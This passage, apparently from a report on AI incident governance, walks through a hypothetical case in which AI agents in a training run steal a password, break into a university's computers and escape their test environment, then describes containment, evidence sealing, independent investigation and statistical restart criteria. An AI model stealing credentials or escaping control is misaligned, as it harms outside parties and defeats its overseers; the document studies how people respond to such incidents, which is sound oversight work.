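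A court-backed monitor has the strongest authority. Volkswagen accepted an independent monitor for three years when it pleaded guilty in 2017 to cheating on emissions tests. California could seek a similar monitor if it wins or settles its case against OpenAI. But a monitor's work may stay private. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC sealed, even though the bank had accepted the monitor to resolve a criminal case.

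### An illustration of the whole process

In a hypothetical incident, a monitor reports that agents in a training run have used a stolen password to enter a university's computers. The on-call engineer cuts the run's network connections and freezes the agents' virtual machines without deleting them. She doesn't need permission, because the company would lose only a few hours of training if the alarm were false.

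That day, the head of security tells the university and sends it the relevant logs. His team makes a sealed copy of the model, transcripts, instructions, network records and a list of the training data. For each file they compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and they send the codes to an outside custodian. The custodian also holds one of the two keys needed to open the sealed copy. The general counsel issues a litigation hold that covers work messages on personal phones, and the company can't lay off anyone on the teams involved until it has consulted the investigators.

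During the first week, the head of security cancels the stolen password, closes the route the agents used and adds monitoring. He and his team make these changes only to the live system. They record the cause each provisional fix assumes and a date for reviewing it.

A committee of independent directors leads the fact-finding and excludes directors who oversaw the company's safety work. Outside evaluators study the model with help from company engineers, while a law firm examines managers' conduct. The two teams share documents and a timeline. The evaluators stay out of the lawyers' privileged interviews and write their own report, so the company cannot easily use privilege to withhold the technical findings. If prosecutors open a case, they choose and question their own witnesses.

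The vice president of research, who approved the run without full monitoring, refuses an interview on her lawyer's advice. The committee removes her from decisions about the restart but doesn't dismiss her yet, because dismissing her would end what influence it has over her. The law firm searches her company messages and finds an email warning her about the missing monitors. She never replied, so nobody can tell whether she read it.

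The directors can repair the approval process without settling that question. They assume she read the warning and overruled it, and they require someone outside the research division to give a second approval for any run without full monitoring. If they are wrong, the extra approval is only a small burden. The published report records her refusal but contains no conclusion about her motives, which a regulator with subpoena power may later be able to establish.

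A chief executive who refused to cooperate would be harder to deal with, because he could order a stopped run restarted himself. The board would need to have already given the committee the power to keep a run stopped. Otherwise the directors might have to choose between giving in and dismissing him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

Six weeks after the incident, the engineers submit a safety case. The evaluators use the sealed copy to repeat the incident 300 times with the fixes in place. No agent escapes, so the evaluators can be about 95% confident that the true escape rate is below 1%. But the developer wants to run 1,200 agents at once, and a rate of 1% would mean about 12 escapes. The committee allows a restart with 50 agents under close supervision and publishes its reasons. Before it will consider a larger run, it requires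 about 3,000 repetitions without an escape, which would lower the upper bound on the rate to roughly 0.1%.

Three months later the evaluators return. They look for new ways out of the test environment, check that the provisional fixes are still in place, and ask junior staff whether managers skip the second approval when a deadline is near. The engineers had blamed training exercises that rewarded agents for finding passwords, but in a new ablation experiment, a model trained without those exercises still steals passwords. The committee withdraws its approval for larger runs, and the evaluators go back to the sealed copy to look for another cause.
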